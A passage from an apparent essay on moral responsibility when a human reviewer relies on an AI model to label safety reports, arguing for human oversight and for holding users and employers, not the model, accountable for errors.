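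She also controls parts of the process that the model doesn't. She wrote the instructions, chose which reports to check, and can find out that a patient's file is missing a page. Lange uses this kind of point to argue for human oversight on epistemic grounds. Even a reliable system sometimes gets cases outside the range it was tested on, and someone has to be able to notice this and overrule it.

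*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* argues that people who use AI enhancements to do and report research are no less responsible for mistakes in the final product because they handed over part of the work, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with the group that designed, marketed and sold the technology. The same seems true of a safety report. A human colleague whose mistake misleads the reviewer can be asked to explain it and bear some of the blame. A model can produce an explanation and an apology, but it loses nothing by being wrong, so its involvement doesn't reduce the responsibility of the people who chose to use it.

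If the reviewer tested the model properly and followed a sensible rule, she may be responsible for explaining and correcting a wrong label without being to blame for it. She also needs the power to act on her judgment. If her employer gives her 400 reports a day and penalises her whenever she departs from the model, she can't read the reports carefully enough to know when to overrule it. Whoever set those terms is then mostly responsible for the resulting mistakes.
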